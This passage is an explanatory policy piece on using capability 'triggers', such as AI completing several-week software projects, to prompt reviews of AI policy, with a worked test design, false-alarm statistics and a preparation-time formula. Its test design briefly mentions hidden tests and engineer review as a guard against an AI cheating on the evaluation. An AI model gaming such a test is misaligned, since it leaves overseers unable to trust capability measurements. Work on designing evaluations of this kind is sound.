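Other decisions can wait for a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance that would prompt policymakers to reconsider a plan. The right trigger depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated AI capabilities, and help for workers on observed job losses and wages. The systems for delivering that help take years to build, so they have to exist before the losses appear. Sarma and colleagues would fund research continuously, because stopping and starting wastes the investment.

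Their report gives two examples of triggers: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume a long wait for AGI. The research trigger is hard to apply. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code, which would meet the threshold if code were the measure of research, but research also includes deciding what to investigate. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute because experts disagreed so much about what such measurements imply.

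The report also warns against triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. It is therefore safer to commit to holding a review when a trigger is reached than to commit to a particular policy.

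### One trigger worked through

RAND's software trigger doesn't specify an exact task length or success rate, and both considerably affect when it would be met. "Several weeks" could mean two working weeks, or 80 hours. If METR's 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours in March 2027. The 80% horizon would reach that length seven to nine months later, in late 2027.

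A usable version could test the AI on 20 new software projects, each of which would take an experienced engineer two to four weeks. The AI gets the same written brief as a person and no further help. Hidden tests check the result, and engineers then decide whether they would accept the work, which guards against cheating. Timing one person on each project would take about 2,400 hours if the projects averaged three weeks, and would cost $360,000 at $150 an hour.

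The developer shouldn't run the test, because it has a stake in the result. METR or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could run it, but would need access to unreleased models, or the trigger might fire months late. The test projects would also have to stay secret and change regularly.

Twenty projects are enough to tell a weak system from a strong one, but too few to measure a system's success rate precisely. The table assumes that a review is unnecessary if the AI's true success rate is 30% and necessary if it is 70%.

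| Projects the AI must complete | Chance of a false alarm at a true rate of 30% | Chance of a missed alarm at a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 9 of 20 | 11% | 0.5% |
| 10 of 20 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 11 of 20 | 1.7% | 5% |

The best pass mark depends on how bad each mistake is. If the two success rates are equally likely and a missed alarm is as bad as a false one, the best mark is 10 or 11. It falls to 9 if a missed alarm is ten times as bad, and to 8 if it is 100 times as bad. People who disagree strongly about the dangers of AI could therefore still agree on nearly the same test.

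False alarms become more likely as testers try more models. With a pass mark of 10, there is a 39% chance that at least one of ten weak models will pass. Requiring a second pass on 20 different projects would cut the chance of a false alarm for any one weak model to about 0.2%, but would double the chance of missing a strong model to about 3%.

A false alarm takes up staff time for a review, and it does more harm if it leads to hasty rules. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that favour large companies, restrictions on useful defensive tools, and research that never happens. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count them. Repeated false alarms would also make officials slower to respond to a real one. A late alarm could leave a government without safeguards against dangerous abilities, or without people who can assess them.

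How late is too late depends on how long preparations take. A department can work backwards from the ability it is worried about:

trigger level = level of concern / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

Suppose the department needs a year to prepare for AI that can complete a month-long project, about 174 working hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in that year, so the trigger should be about 17 hours. METR's measurements passed that level during 2026, so the department should already have started preparing. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the trigger would be 53 hours, which AI hadn't reached by METR's November reading.

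The department can limit the harm from a mistake by responding in stages. At 17 hours it might only hire evaluators and draft rules, and bring the rules into force only after a stronger result. It should also set a review date in case no result arrives, because the trigger would not be met if a company withheld its best model.
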